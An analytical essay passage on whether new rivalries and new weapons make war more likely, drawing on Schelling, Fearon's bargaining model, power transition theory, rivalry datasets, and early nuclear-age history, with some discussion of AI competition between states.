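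But ignorance can hide a real danger. Jervis remarks that the 1950s would have been more hazardous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their nuclear forces were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. Attacking did offer an advantage then, and knowing this would have added to the danger at least until the two sides had replaced the vulnerable forces. In 1914, better knowledge of the weapons would have made the situation safer, because leaders saw an advantage in attacking that didn't exist.

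### Limits that nobody signed

Rivals can restrain one another without a treaty. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on poison gas, which the European powers did not use against each other's armies in the Second World War. Schelling thinks each side held back because the other could reply in kind, not because they had all signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed gas. The protocol only gave them an arrangement they could keep if they chose to.

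Schelling calls this kind of adjustment tacit bargaining. Each side chooses its limits by guessing what the other will accept, knowing that the other is guessing too. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, an essay on his best-known book, quotes his description of the outcome as "a point from which neither expects the other to retreat". Such a point has to stand out. A retreating army may make its stand at a river because everyone can see why it would stop there and not a mile further on. If the enemy crosses, the defenders may conclude that it won't stop at all. For the same reason, a ban on all gas is easier to keep than a ban on most of it. "Some gas", Schelling observed, raises questions about how much and where, and the two sides would have to settle them during a war.

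This is a problem for technologies that improve by degrees. Both sides can see whether anyone has used a nuclear weapon, but they can't agree as easily on how much a military may rely on software, and each can honestly believe that it has stayed within the limit.

Tacit bargaining also requires both sides to interpret acts in roughly the same way. *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling's 1960 book, grants that a state's moves may be ambiguous or even deliberately deceptive, but says that they have "an evidential quality that mere speech has not". Different observers can take the same move as evidence of different things. *Thomas Schelling and War as Bargaining and Coercion*, a chapter in a history of American strategic thought, identifies this as a limitation of Schelling's approach, which presupposed that adversaries shared a process for reaching agreements. Rivals who have just begun to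 compete, or who have just acquired a new kind of weapon, may not yet have such a process.

Some limits eventually become norms in a stronger sense than Schelling's argument required. *Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour, so breaking one brings disapproval as well as retaliation. One sign of a norm is that states feel obliged to justify breaking it. When the United States gave reasons for continuing to use land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised the emerging norm against them.

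They describe three stages. At first, a few committed people try to persuade governments to adopt a norm. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, did this after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, and his efforts led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. Once a critical mass of states has accepted the norm, others follow, partly because they feel pressure to conform and partly to look legitimate. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it, as they have with the immunity of medical staff in war.

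The first stage can last a long time. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty countries, and about 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. Dunant's cause moved much faster, with the first convention coming only five years after Solferino, so the suffrage example doesn't predict how long other norms will take. But many norms never reach the point where other states begin to follow. A technology that changes every few months may be obsolete before anyone has settled how states should use it.

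### Reading a first use

If one state used a new system to blind a rival's early-warning radar for ten minutes, the rival would have to decide whether this was a test, a warning or the start of an attack. If nothing like it had happened before, the rival would have no past incidents to show what usually follows, and the attacker would never have seen how the rival responds to this kind of act.

The mathematician Laplace proposed a rule that shows roughly how much a record of past incidents helps in judging the next one. Someone who starts with no idea how often an event leads to harm, and then sees n harmless cases and no harmful ones, should put the chance of harm next time at 1/(n + 2). That chance is one half for the first incident and falls below 10 percent only after nine harmless ones. A government that would retaliate at anything above 10 percent would therefore retaliate the first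 time, and might never see the harmless cases that would have reassured it.

Any real government knows more than that. It can check whether the other side's army is mobilising, and it has some idea whether the two countries are in a dispute worth fighting over, so its estimate for a first incident would usually be much lower than a half. Still, it has only these indirect signs to rely on, and its leaders may have only minutes to weigh them.

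The victim also has to consider that if it lets the first incident pass, the attacker may conclude that such acts are acceptable and repeat them. The victim might therefore respond more harshly than the damage deserves, to try to set a limit. The attacker, who did not know it was setting a precedent, may see the response as unprovoked.

### The ambiguous years before AGI

Sarah Kreps applies this reasoning to AI in her chapter of the collection she wrote with colleagues. She defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many kinds of thinking. She argues that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when governments are deeply unsure of what their rivals can do, what they intend and what would provoke them. In her view, this uncertainty leads to miscalculation more than the power of the technology does. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to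 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba and several near misses.

Kreps thinks AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons were. Missiles are physical objects that an adversary can count, whereas progress in AI lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, and a developer can copy code, hide it or show only part of it. Commercial companies also do much of the leading work, on timetables that may not match their governments' plans. A government might therefore have trouble judging its own country's position, let alone its rival's, and a company's decision could alarm a foreign government even if no official intended it.

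In the worked example, A's estimate of q could stay in the dangerous middle range for years. Kreps expects this ambiguous period to be long because she puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, with systems that share some of its properties arriving sooner. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to the truth, the period will be much shorter than Kreps expects, but the two governments will also have less time to learn each other's limits.

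She assumes a "moderate level of transparency", in which important governments and companies can follow one another's progress through test results, the amount of computing in use and what developers disclose about their models, without needing to see the full designs or training data. That much visibility would make the ambiguity that worries her smaller than her comparison with missiles suggests. Without it, though, it isn't clear how governments would know when the dangerous period had ended. Test results may also be a poor guide to how a system would perform in a war, which is what a rival most needs to know.

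Kreps expects AGI itself to reduce the ambiguity, which is part of her case for moving faster. She hopes it will serve as "cognitive infrastructure", simulating how a crisis might unfold and warning leaders how others could read their actions. Such a tool might well help where analysts disagree because war is complicated, but it would help much less with what a rival deliberately hides. In Fearon's theory, governments conceal and exaggerate because they benefit from it, and they would have the same reason to feed false data into a shared simulation. The quality of each side's AGI could also become a new secret. Kreps acknowledges that such systems could reinforce leaders' mistakes if leaders treated the results as neutral truth, and that a state that disclosed more than its rival could put itself at a disadvantage.

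Others who draw on Fearon's explanation of war put less weight on ignorance. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of his mechanisms to a race for superintelligence and treats commitment problems as more serious. If that is right, perfect knowledge of a rival's AI programme might not prevent war, because a government could use it to work out how little time it had left to attack.

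### Whether ignorance makes leaders careful

A government that doesn't know what its rival can do may choose not to risk a war. Fearon's model supports this up to a point. Leaders who dislike risk will accept a wider range of settlements, and they would avoid some wars even if fighting took no lives or resources. He also argues that weapons that make both total victory and total defeat more likely make war less attractive if states care above all about survival, although people usually think such weapons encourage war.

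In the worked example, caution cuts the range of q over which A risks war by about half. Suppose A values half of the prize at 71 percent of the whole and four-fifths of it at 89 percent (the square roots of the shares), with war still worth 0.3 to it. At a q of 0.4, the low offer is now worth 0.6 × 0.89 + 0.4 × 0.3, or about 0.66. The generous offer is worth 0.71, so A makes it and avoids war. The cutoff has fallen from 0.6 to about 0.31. But if A puts the chance of a hidden system at 30 percent, it still makes the low offer and accepts a 30 percent chance of war.

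This kind of restraint depends on leaders realising how little they know. Russia's leaders felt sure in 1904 that they would beat Japan, so they were not cautious. When attack has the advantage, a frightened government may also decide that waiting is riskier than attacking. States have used cyber weapons and drones for years under few agreed rules, and their behaviour is better evidence about caution than any of these calculations.

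Learning more can lead a state to take a risk it had been avoiding. Suppose the original A, which doesn't mind gambling, puts q at 0.7. It makes the generous offer, and there is peace. Then its spies produce a report that is equally likely to lower q to 0.5 or raise it to 0.9. If q falls to 0.5, A switches to the low offer, which carries a 50 percent chance of war, so the chance of war before the report arrives is 25 percent. A still wants the report, because it raises A's expected share from 0.5 to 0.525. Complete knowledge would bring the chance of war back to zero, but before reaching it, A goes through a period when it knows enough to risk the low offer but can't be sure the other side will accept. The most dangerous years might then come some time after the start, when each side has begun to think that it understands the other.

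## The case that danger comes later, and the record of past rivalries

Power transition theory, the steps-to-war account and the peaking-power argument all put the greatest danger some way into a competition. In power transition theory, a challenger fights only once it has roughly caught up with the leading state. In the steps-to-war account, a series of crises, alliances and arms races makes both sides more willing to fight. In the peaking-power argument, the danger comes when a rising state sees its rise coming to an end. Researchers have tested parts of these theories on two centuries of disputes and wars, and some of the same data are relevant to whether young rivalries are the most dangerous.

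### War at the point of overtaking

The political scientist A.F.K. Organski set out power transition theory in 1958. In his account, the strongest state of an era arranges international affairs to suit itself and its friends. A large country that industrialises later will grow faster for several decades. At first it is too weak to challenge arrangements it dislikes, and eventually it may be so strong that nobody would resist it. War is most likely in between, when the two states are about equal and the challenger is still dissatisfied. This contradicts the older idea that equality keeps the peace because neither side can be confident of winning.

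Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They compared the strongest states with one another over periods between 1860 and 1975. They measured power by gross national product and called two states equal if the weaker had at least 80 percent of the stronger's output. Of their twenty cases, four involved unequal states, six involved equal states with neither overtaking the other, and ten involved one state overtaking the other. Major war occurred in five of the ten cases with an overtaking and in none of the others.

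If the five wars had been distributed at random among the twenty cases, all five would have coincided with overtakings only about 1.6 percent of the time. But that calculation treats the cases as independent, and they weren't, because each world war set several great powers against one another and could supply more than one case. Half of the overtakings were also peaceful. Organski had originally expected the challenger to attack shortly before it drew level, but he and Kugler concluded from their data that war tended to come after the challenger had moved ahead.

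In Fearon's bargaining framework, equal power has no special significance. Suppose the existing order gives the leading state 0.9 of a prize worth 1 and the challenger 0.1, and war would cost each side 0.1. Once the challenger's chance of winning passes 20 percent, it gains from fighting unless the leader offers it more. If the leader keeps raising its offer as the challenger grows, reaching 50 percent makes no particular difference. If the leader refuses, the challenger has a motive for war long before the two are equal. Power transition theorists would call such a challenger dissatisfied, but its dissatisfaction comes from the gap between its power and its share, which can open early in its rise.

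### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, popularized the idea in *Destined for War* (2017). In five hundred years of history, he found sixteen cases of a rising power threatening to displace a ruling one, and counted twelve that ended in war. He calls this danger the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reports that prominent politicians in Washington have endorsed the argument, while other scholars, including Steve Chan and Richard Hanania, have found flaws in how Allison chose his cases.

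Allison's total of sixteen depends on which countries he counted as rising and ruling, and some of his choices are odd. He counts Japan before 1941 as a rising power that threatened to displace the United States, but the American economy was about five times as large as Japan's, so that war may not belong in the count. He also counts Germany's rise within Europe since the 1990s as a case in which Britain and France avoided war, though they were Germany's allies and hardly anyone expected them to fight it.

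Small changes to Allison's list would greatly change the rate of war. Removing three wars as doubtful transitions and adding five peaceful ones that he might have missed would lower it from 75 to 50 percent. Even if his sixteen cases were a random sample of all such contests, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 48 and 93 percent. Three of his four peaceful cases date from the twentieth century or later, and both cases that began after 1945 were peaceful. That might be due to nuclear weapons, American alliances or chance, but two cases are too few to tell which.

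The count is even less useful on timing. Allison dates most of his contests to a century or part of one, so the count doesn't distinguish a war in the fifth year of a challenge from one in the fiftieth. Allison also groups wars that the rising power started with wars that the ruling power started out of fear. He and Heeks note that Chan objects to the assumption that the rising state is the one that wants to overturn the existing order. In a preventive war, the declining state attacks first, possibly long before its rival could displace it.

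### When a rise is about to end

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue in *Danger Zone* (2022) that a rising state turns reckless when its growth slows, its rivals band together and its leaders conclude that they will never again be so well placed. While it still expects to keep growing, it has good reason to be patient, since it will be able to get better terms later. Their main examples are Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil. Japan's leaders also knew that new American warships would soon make the odds much worse, and they attacked that December.

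Brands and Beckley see the same pattern in China, with its shrinking workforce, slower growth, heavy debts and increasingly well-armed neighbours. They think the danger is greatest in the 2020s and expect a longer but less acute competition after that.

This is another form of the argument from shifting power, except that the state about to decline is the one that has been rising. The usual commitment problem applies. But a country's growth can slow without the country declining relative to its rival. If its growth falls from 8 to 4 percent a year, it still gains on a rival growing at 2 percent and has a reason to wait. Whether China is declining relative to America depends on the measure. At market exchange rates, its economy fell from roughly three-quarters the size of America's in 2021 to roughly two-thirds in 2024. Adjusted for China's lower prices, it was larger than America's in both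 years.

Some powers have peaked without attacking anyone. Japan's growth fell from about 4 percent a year in the 1980s to about 1 percent in the 1990s, and Japan stayed peaceful. The Soviet economy stagnated in the 1980s, and the Soviet leadership let go of its empire in eastern Europe. These cases could be treated as exceptions, since Japan was a democracy under American protection and the Soviet Union had a reforming leader. But there have been so few great powers that each exception makes the theory harder to test.

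For the United States and China, the argument doesn't clearly contradict the claim that rivalries are especially dangerous early on. If their rivalry began with the 2018 trade war, the 2020s are both its first decade and, according to Brands and Beckley, the end of China's rise, so a war in those years would fit either explanation.

### Crises that harden a rivalry

John Vasquez developed the steps-to-war account in *The War Puzzle* (1993) and later tested it with Paul Senese. In this account, the path to war usually starts with two states that disagree over territory. Each does what its advisers consider prudent by finding allies, building up its forces and standing firm in a crisis. The other takes this as a threat and does the same. After a crisis that ends badly, hardliners in both capitals argue that their side was too weak, and the two governments enter the next crisis with more weapons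 and less room to compromise. Each step makes war more likely, though none makes it certain, and going through several steps takes time.

Leng (1983), in *When Will They Ever Learn?*, studied six pairs of states that had each been through three crises in a row, 18 disputes in all. He expected leaders of evenly matched states to bargain in the same way again if they had got what they wanted in the last crisis, and to be more coercive if they had failed, because they would decide that they hadn't shown enough power or resolve. States did become more coercive after failures, by a statistically significant margin. Russia looks like an example. It gave way to Austria and Germany over Bosnia in 1909 and was much less willing to do so in July 1914.

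The sample is small, since three crises give each pair only two occasions to apply a lesson. Leng also chose pairs that had three crises, so two governments that were frightened by their first crisis and took care to avoid another would not be in his data.

Leng, in *Bargaining and Learning in Recurring Crises*, later followed the Soviet-American, Egyptian-Israeli and Indo-Pakistani rivalries crisis by crisis. The lessons that leaders drew most often led to tactics that increased hostility and made war more likely in the next dispute. This is a serious problem for the claim that the early stages of a rivalry are especially dangerous, which assumes that experience teaches each state where the other's limits are. Leaders often learned to push harder, and two states that both do this can understand each other quite well and still move toward war.

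The evidence linking arms races to war looked very strong at first. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. War followed 23 of the 28 that took place during an arms race, and only 3 of the other 71. Paul Diehl repeated the count in 1983, using a different measure of arms build-ups and not splitting large wars into many separate pairs of countries. In his data, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up on both sides led to war, and 10 of the 13 wars had no such build-up before them.

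Even Wallace's original numbers would not show that arms races cause wars, because states also arm when they think a war is coming. If two governments expect to fight in three years and both start building tanks, an arms race will come before the war whether or not the tanks helped cause it. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know how likely war was before the arming began, and nobody has a good measure of that.

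### Conflict over the life of a rivalry

Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (2000), studied how conflict changes as a rivalry ages. They used a record of militarised disputes, confrontations in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, from 1816 to 1992. They found 1,166 rivalries. Only 63, about 5 percent, were enduring, with at least six disputes over at least twenty years.

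Diehl and Goertz measured how severe each dispute was within the enduring rivalries. In most cases, severity settled early at a level typical of that pair of states and then fluctuated around it until the rivalry ended. It did not fall over time, as it should have if rivals learned to live with each other, or rise, as it should have if each crisis made the next one worse. They compare this with punctuated equilibrium, a theory in evolutionary biology in which species stay much the same for long periods and then change abruptly. In their account, large shocks, such as a world war or a country's independence, start and end most enduring rivalries. India and Pakistan fought their first war within months of independence in 1947 and fought again in 1965, 1971 and 1999.

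In a flat record, the first ten years of an enduring rivalry are about as violent as the next ten. That fits poorly with the early-danger claim and also with the steps-to-war account, in which tension builds over time. But the severity of disputes isn't quite the same as the chance of war. A rivalry could have disputes of similar severity throughout and still have its one war near the beginning.

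Most rivalries never become enduring. In *An Evolutionary Approach To the Study of Interstate Rivalry*, Hensel (1999) studied how some of them do. He treated rivalry as growing out of a series of confrontations, with the first two forming an early phase, the third to fifth an intermediate phase, and any later ones an advanced phase. As two states built up a longer history of conflict, their relationship became "locked in" and they found it harder to avoid another confrontation. What happened in earlier confrontations could speed up this process or reverse it.

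Hensel's result is compatible with Diehl and Goertz's because the two studies measure different things. Hensel measured how likely a pair of states was to clash again, while Diehl and Goertz measured how severe the clashes were among pairs that kept having them. Disputes can become more likely without becoming more severe. In that case the yearly risk of war would probably still rise, because there would be more occasions for a war to start.

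In *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics* (2007), Michael Colaresi, Karen Rasler and William Thompson identified rivals from diplomatic histories rather than by counting disputes. They listed more than 170 pairs of states since 1816 whose leaders regarded each other as competitors, threats and enemies. Such rivals were on opposite sides in about three-quarters of the wars since then, and in about nine-tenths of those after 1945. They also found that crises between rivals became more likely to end in war as they accumulated, which supports the view that the risk grows with experience.

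In an earlier article, *Strategic Rivalries, Protracted Conflict, and Crisis Escalation*, Colaresi and Thompson compared their concept of rivalry with protracted conflict, the concept used in the International Crisis Behavior project's data on crises. Both concern states with a history of serious disagreements that they might settle by force, but Colaresi and Thompson argue that rivalry has fewer limitations as a concept. They then test how rivalry combines with other causes of escalation. Their approach helps with a problem in Leng's study, because two states can count as rivals before they have had three crises, or even one.

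### Short rivalries and disputed start dates

Wars can end rivalries, so a study of long rivalries leaves out many of the early wars that would support the early-danger claim. If one state defeats and occupies another in the third year of a rivalry, the pair never reaches the 20 years and six disputes that define an enduring rivalry. Even if half of all wars happened this way, the data on the 63 enduring rivalries would not show it. Diehl and Goertz also recorded short rivalries, but their finding about stable conflict comes from the long ones.

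Putting the short rivalries back in creates the opposite problem. Suppose that 50 of 100 new rivalries have a 10 percent chance of war each year, the other 50 have a 1 percent chance, and a war ends the rivalry. In the first year the average risk is 5.5 percent. Twenty years later, most of the dangerous pairs have fought and dropped out, and the average among the rest is about 2.2 percent. Someone looking only at the averages would conclude that rivalries get safer with age, even though no pair of states has learned anything or become safer.

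A similar effect could produce Hensel's result without locking in. Suppose that half of all pairs have an 80 percent chance of another dispute after each one, and the other half have a 40 percent chance. After the first dispute, 60 percent of the pairs go on to another. The pairs that stop are mostly the calmer ones, so the more quarrelsome pairs make up a growing share of those that remain. After the fifth dispute, about 78 percent go on to a sixth. The overall chance of another dispute rises with the number of past disputes, even though each pair's own chance stays the same.

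Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing pairs of states that are alike in other ways, such as whether they share a border, are both democracies or are close in strength. They can't match them on everything that matters, and hatred between two governments is particularly hard to measure before they have clashed. The title of Colaresi and Thompson's 2002 article, "Hot Spots or Hot Hands?", refers to two possible explanations for repeated crises: some pairs may be dangerous from the start, or one crisis may make the next more likely. Both are probably true to some degree.

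How researchers date a rivalry can also create a pattern. If they count it from its first militarised dispute until a set number of years have passed without another, its first year is violent and its last years are peaceful by definition. Counting from when leaders began to see each other as enemies avoids this, but requires judgments that historians may dispute. Thompson and his colleagues divide the American rivalry with Communist China in two, from 1949 to 1972 and from 1996 onwards, which makes the present rivalry 30 years old in 2026.

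Researchers disagree widely about which states have been rivals. Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson compared six lists of rivalries and found that the longest had 290, but only 23 rivalries were on all six. Two researchers using sound methods could therefore reach different results about the age at which rivalries are most dangerous, just because they started from different lists.

This problem is even worse in studies of famous wars. As Lake and Wan (2025) recount, most of the older research looked only at wars that had occurred. When scholars included every pair of states that could have fought, they found that war is quite rare, even between states with real conflicts of interest. Scholars explaining how the crises before 1914 led to war have to compare them with the many crises that did not. Otherwise they will identify causes, such as a rising power or an unsettled dispute, that were just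 as common in peacetime.

### Expected shifts in power

An approaching shift in power may matter more than the age of a rivalry, and the age doesn't reliably show whether a shift is coming. Organski and Kugler could measure only shifts that happened, but the preventive war argument depends on the shifts leaders expected. Some of those shifts may never have happened because war prevented them.

Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson tried to measure those expectations in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power, then used the forecasts to estimate its chance of winning a future war against another state. They found that when a state's expected chance of winning went up, the other state was more likely to start a war against it.

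This is the most direct statistical support for the argument from shifting power, although it depends on the forecasts resembling what leaders believed at the time. Russia's leaders in 1904 would have rated Japan much weaker than any sensible model would. A forecast based on past trends would also miss a secret weapons programme or a surprising invention, the shifts most likely to frighten a rival. But states that expect to be attacked may slow or hide their growth, so the data could understate how dangerous an open and rapid rise would be.

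*Unfair fights* places the danger earlier in a state's rise than power transition theory does. It looked at states that expected a shift in power because their rivals were pursuing nuclear weapons. The risk of conflict was greatest when a much stronger state faced a weak but rising one, and was not especially high when the rising state was approaching or passing its rival in strength. The study attributes the difference partly to how damaging a war would be, which depends on the balance of power at the outset. It also points to the value leaders place on certainty, since a government that is almost sure to win has more to lose by waiting than one whose chances are already uncertain.

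The earlier worked example of shifting power gives the same result, since a stronger declining state will fight over a smaller shift. If its superiority also halves its losses from war, the smallest shift over which a state with a 90 percent chance of winning would fight drops further, from 0.022 to about 0.017. The strong state is tempted to act early in the shift, while its rival is still weak.

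*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) extends the bargaining model to shifts that last many periods, and shows that slow but persistent shifts can also cause a preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. Suppose, in the earlier example, that war costs each side 1 and that the declining state, not its rival, makes the later offers. A shift in a single year then has to exceed 0.256 to make war unavoidable, but a shift of only 0.13 a year is enough if it lasts three years.

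In that example, the declining state can get 5 by fighting now. After three years, its rival's chance of winning will have risen from 40 to 79 percent, so it will be able to get 10 × 0.79 − 1 = 6.9 by fighting. At the example's discount rate, 6.9 in three years is worth about 5.03 today. The two states would therefore need at least 10.03 between them to keep the peace, but the whole prize is worth only 10. The declining state foresees the whole three-year shift, so it fights at the beginning, although no single year's change would have been a reason for war.

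A declining state has reason to delay war when the fast part of the shift is still far off. If the balance of power will stay the same for ten years and then start to move, the state does better to enjoy its good terms for most of that time and fight only when the change is close. Such a war could come decades into a rivalry but still early in the shift that caused it. The result also answers the objection to power transition theory that economic growth is too slow to create a commitment problem. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". That rarity matters less if slow shifts can also create a commitment problem, although the slow shift in this example is still much faster than any produced by ordinary growth.

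*Putin's Preventive War*, published in 2025, uses the theory to explain Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. It assumes the theory is valid and uses it to interpret incomplete facts about what Russia's leaders were thinking. The explanation may be a good one, but it can't test the theory, so it would be circular to count the invasion as confirmation.

### How much of the early-danger claim survives

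The broadest version of the claim is that rivalries start out dangerous and calm down as the two sides get to know each other. The record gives it little support. Diehl and Goertz found no general decline in severity, Hensel found that further conflict became more likely, and Leng found leaders learning to be more aggressive. None of them measured the chance of war in each year of every rivalry, including the short ones, and a study that did might find more danger near the start. Even that result would be weak evidence that experience makes rivals safer until someone separates learning from the effect of dangerous pairs dropping out.

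A more modest version of the claim fits the data better. Rivalries don't seem to begin with a safe period in which conflict builds up slowly. Enduring rivals reach their usual level of conflict early, and some, like India and Pakistan, go to war almost at once. A government in a new rivalry has good reason to be careful, but no reason to expect the danger to pass after the first ten years.

Of the arguments that the early stages are especially dangerous, the one based on shifting power is the best supported. Here "early" means early in the shift, however old the rivalry is. Bell and Johnson's results support the idea that states attack rivals they expect to become stronger, and *Unfair fights* suggests that the temptation to attack is greatest while the rival is still weak. Power transition theory puts the danger later in the rise, but its main test has only twenty cases, and Allison's count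 depends too much on his own choices to add much.

These studies offer much less evidence on whether the danger depends on how new a technology is. Their data cover disputes, wars, economic output and military strength, but rarely what each side knew about a new weapon or which uses of it the other would tolerate. If two old rivals are most likely to misjudge each other in the years after a new weapon appears, a study that sorts cases by the age of the rivalry would probably not show it.

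## The first decades of nuclear weapons, and states new to them

People who think rivalries are most dangerous early on usually point, as Kreps does, to the years from 1945 to 1962. The period shows that early years can be dangerous, but it is less helpful in explaining why, because the weapons, the rivalry and the Soviet Union's nuclear status were all new. The United States dropped the first atomic bombs in August 1945, it and the Soviet Union became rivals within about a year, and the Soviet Union broke the American monopoly in August 1949. Telling these causes apart requires looking at what each government got wrong, or at rivalries that were already old when one side acquired the bomb.

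### The American monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had the bomb, but it expected its relative power to decline once the Soviet Union built one. Stalin could not have made a believable promise not to exploit that shift. If expected shifts in power cause preventive attacks, we might expect to find one in this period.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in his article "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89) that American thinking about preventive war was surprisingly widespread from 1945 until late 1954. Gentile, who studied American war planning up to 1950, adds that leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first offended a strong national ideal, so the documents may understate how many favoured it. When Navy Secretary Francis Matthews openly called in August 1950 for a willingness to start a war to compel peace, the State Department disowned his speech. A week later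 the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

There were practical objections too. In May 1949, according to the historian David Holloway, a committee told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Red Army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. In the earlier worked example, no shift in power is large enough to cause a war if fighting would do the declining state 5 units of harm instead of 1. American planners seem to have thought the harm to their side would be nearer the higher figure.

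The monopoly ended sooner than they expected. American intelligence had given mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and the CIA repeated that forecast on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. In Bas and Coe's model, too, a programme can finish while the observer is still waiting for it to look dangerous.

After one test, the Soviet Union still had few bombs and poor means of delivering them, so the shift in power was incomplete. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a secret strategy paper, warned that within four or five years Moscow could launch a devastating surprise attack. It considered four courses: carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of American and allied strength. It recommended the build-up and rejected war, partly because Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant and partly because atomic bombing alone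 would probably not make the Soviet government surrender. The paper seemed likely to be shelved until war broke out in Korea that June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The military budget request then rose from under $13 billion in the spring of 1950 to over $60 billion in 1951, according to Teaching American History's edition of the paper.

The simple bargaining model leaves out this option, since its declining state must either fight or accept worse terms. The United States had a large enough economy to slow its decline through spending. A state with less spare capacity might find war more tempting.

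Rearmament also changed when preventive war was most tempting. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, points out that the build-up took two years to transform the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. In September 1953, eight years after Hiroshima and four years after the Soviet test, the United States was better able to fight than it had been in 1949, and a president was still weighing preventive war. Eisenhower wrote that month to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race might force them to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start a war at the best available moment. Eleven months later he told reporters that preventive war was an impossibility. Paul Nitze, who had drafted most of NSC 68, had already complained that the country was turning into "a sort of hedge-hog" by the time the administration settled on an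 essentially defensive strategy at the end of 1954.

### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

China in the early 1960s was a much weaker target, with a handful of nuclear sites and no means of striking the United States. Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified files in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* to show how seriously Washington considered an attack. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be the worst event of the decade. In July 1963 Kennedy sent an envoy to ask Khrushchev whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that those without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest and that China would become more restrained once it had them.

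At the end of that month, the Pentagon asked for a plan to attack with conventional bombs. The Joint Chiefs finished it in December, and it needed so many flights that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack instead. Officials also discussed a raid by commandos from Taiwan. Kennedy wondered whether the aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men so far inland would be shot down.

It was still unclear how much a Chinese bomb would matter when a study by Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, circulated in October 1963. Johnson concluded that it would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could destroy China but China could not destroy the United States. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that he thought even intercontinental missiles would not change this. The National Security Archive, a research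 institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that he also expected the bomb to have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack.

In April 1964 Johnson assessed a possible attack on China's nuclear sites. He thought bombing might delay the programme by four or five years, but that China would probably rebuild underground, with stronger air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He also thought the United States might miss some of the sites.

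That last worry was well founded. Intelligence analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as every other country's had. Johnson, relying on their data, thought China might never be able to complete its uranium plant at Lanzhou. But the plant had produced weapons-grade uranium by mid-January. In Debs and Monteiro's account, secrecy makes an attack more tempting because the stronger state fears a fait accompli. Here it also would have made an attack less useful, because the attacker wouldn't have known which buildings mattered.

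On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson agreed with his advisers that it was better to let China test than to attack without provocation. A month later CIA scientists predicted that China would test within six to eight months, but it tested the next day.

The decision fits the theory that states don't fight over small shifts in power. But Johnson was also running for election as the candidate of peace and wanted to avoid a wider war in Vietnam, which could also explain it. Officials were most alarmed when they knew least about the programme and hadn't yet analysed its consequences. Kennedy probably never saw the State Department study, and Burr and Richelson think it's impossible to say what he would have done had he lived. If China had tested in 1962, before the study existed, Kennedy would have had to decide while expecting the worst.

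### Korea, Berlin and Cuba

According to a declassified summary published by the National Security Archive, Dulles thought the greatest danger of global war would come from Soviet miscalculation of American intentions, from further Western success in what Moscow saw as its encirclement, or from a collapse of the American defence effort. Fear of encirclement is a worry about shifting power, and miscalculation should be most dangerous when rivals are new to each other. Both were present to some degree in the crises of those years.

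Stalin refused Kim Il Sung's requests to invade South Korea until early 1950. A Soviet account of their talks that spring says he changed his mind because the Communists had won in China and because he believed Americans were less inclined to intervene now that Moscow had the bomb. Truman sent forces within days of the invasion. Stalin misjudged this partly because the weapon was new and nobody knew what difference a second nuclear power would make. American officials were also guessing. "NSC-68", a chapter in the Paul Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, reports that by early 1950 Nitze already thought the chance of war was "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn.

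The United States made the worse error that October, when it took a Chinese warning for a bluff. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would fight if American troops entered North Korea. The United States had no embassy there and distrusted the ambassador. Chinese armies crossed into Korea about two weeks after the warning. The newness of the rivalry explains this error well, because the People's Republic was a year old and had no record of carrying out such threats. The error can't be put down to the newness of nuclear weapons, since China had none and knowingly went to war against a state that did.

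Berlin is the best evidence that unsettled rules make crises more likely. The city lay deep inside the Soviet zone of occupied Germany. In November 1945 the occupying powers agreed in writing on three air corridors to it, but the Western governments had no comparable agreement for roads and railways. In June 1948 Stalin closed the roads, railways and canals. His forces harassed aircraft in the corridors but did not shoot them down, and he misjudged how much the West could carry by air. He gave up after eleven months. The air corridors may have stayed open because they had been agreed in writing, but Stalin may also have left them open because stopping an aircraft meant firing at it, whereas he could close a railway without killing anyone.

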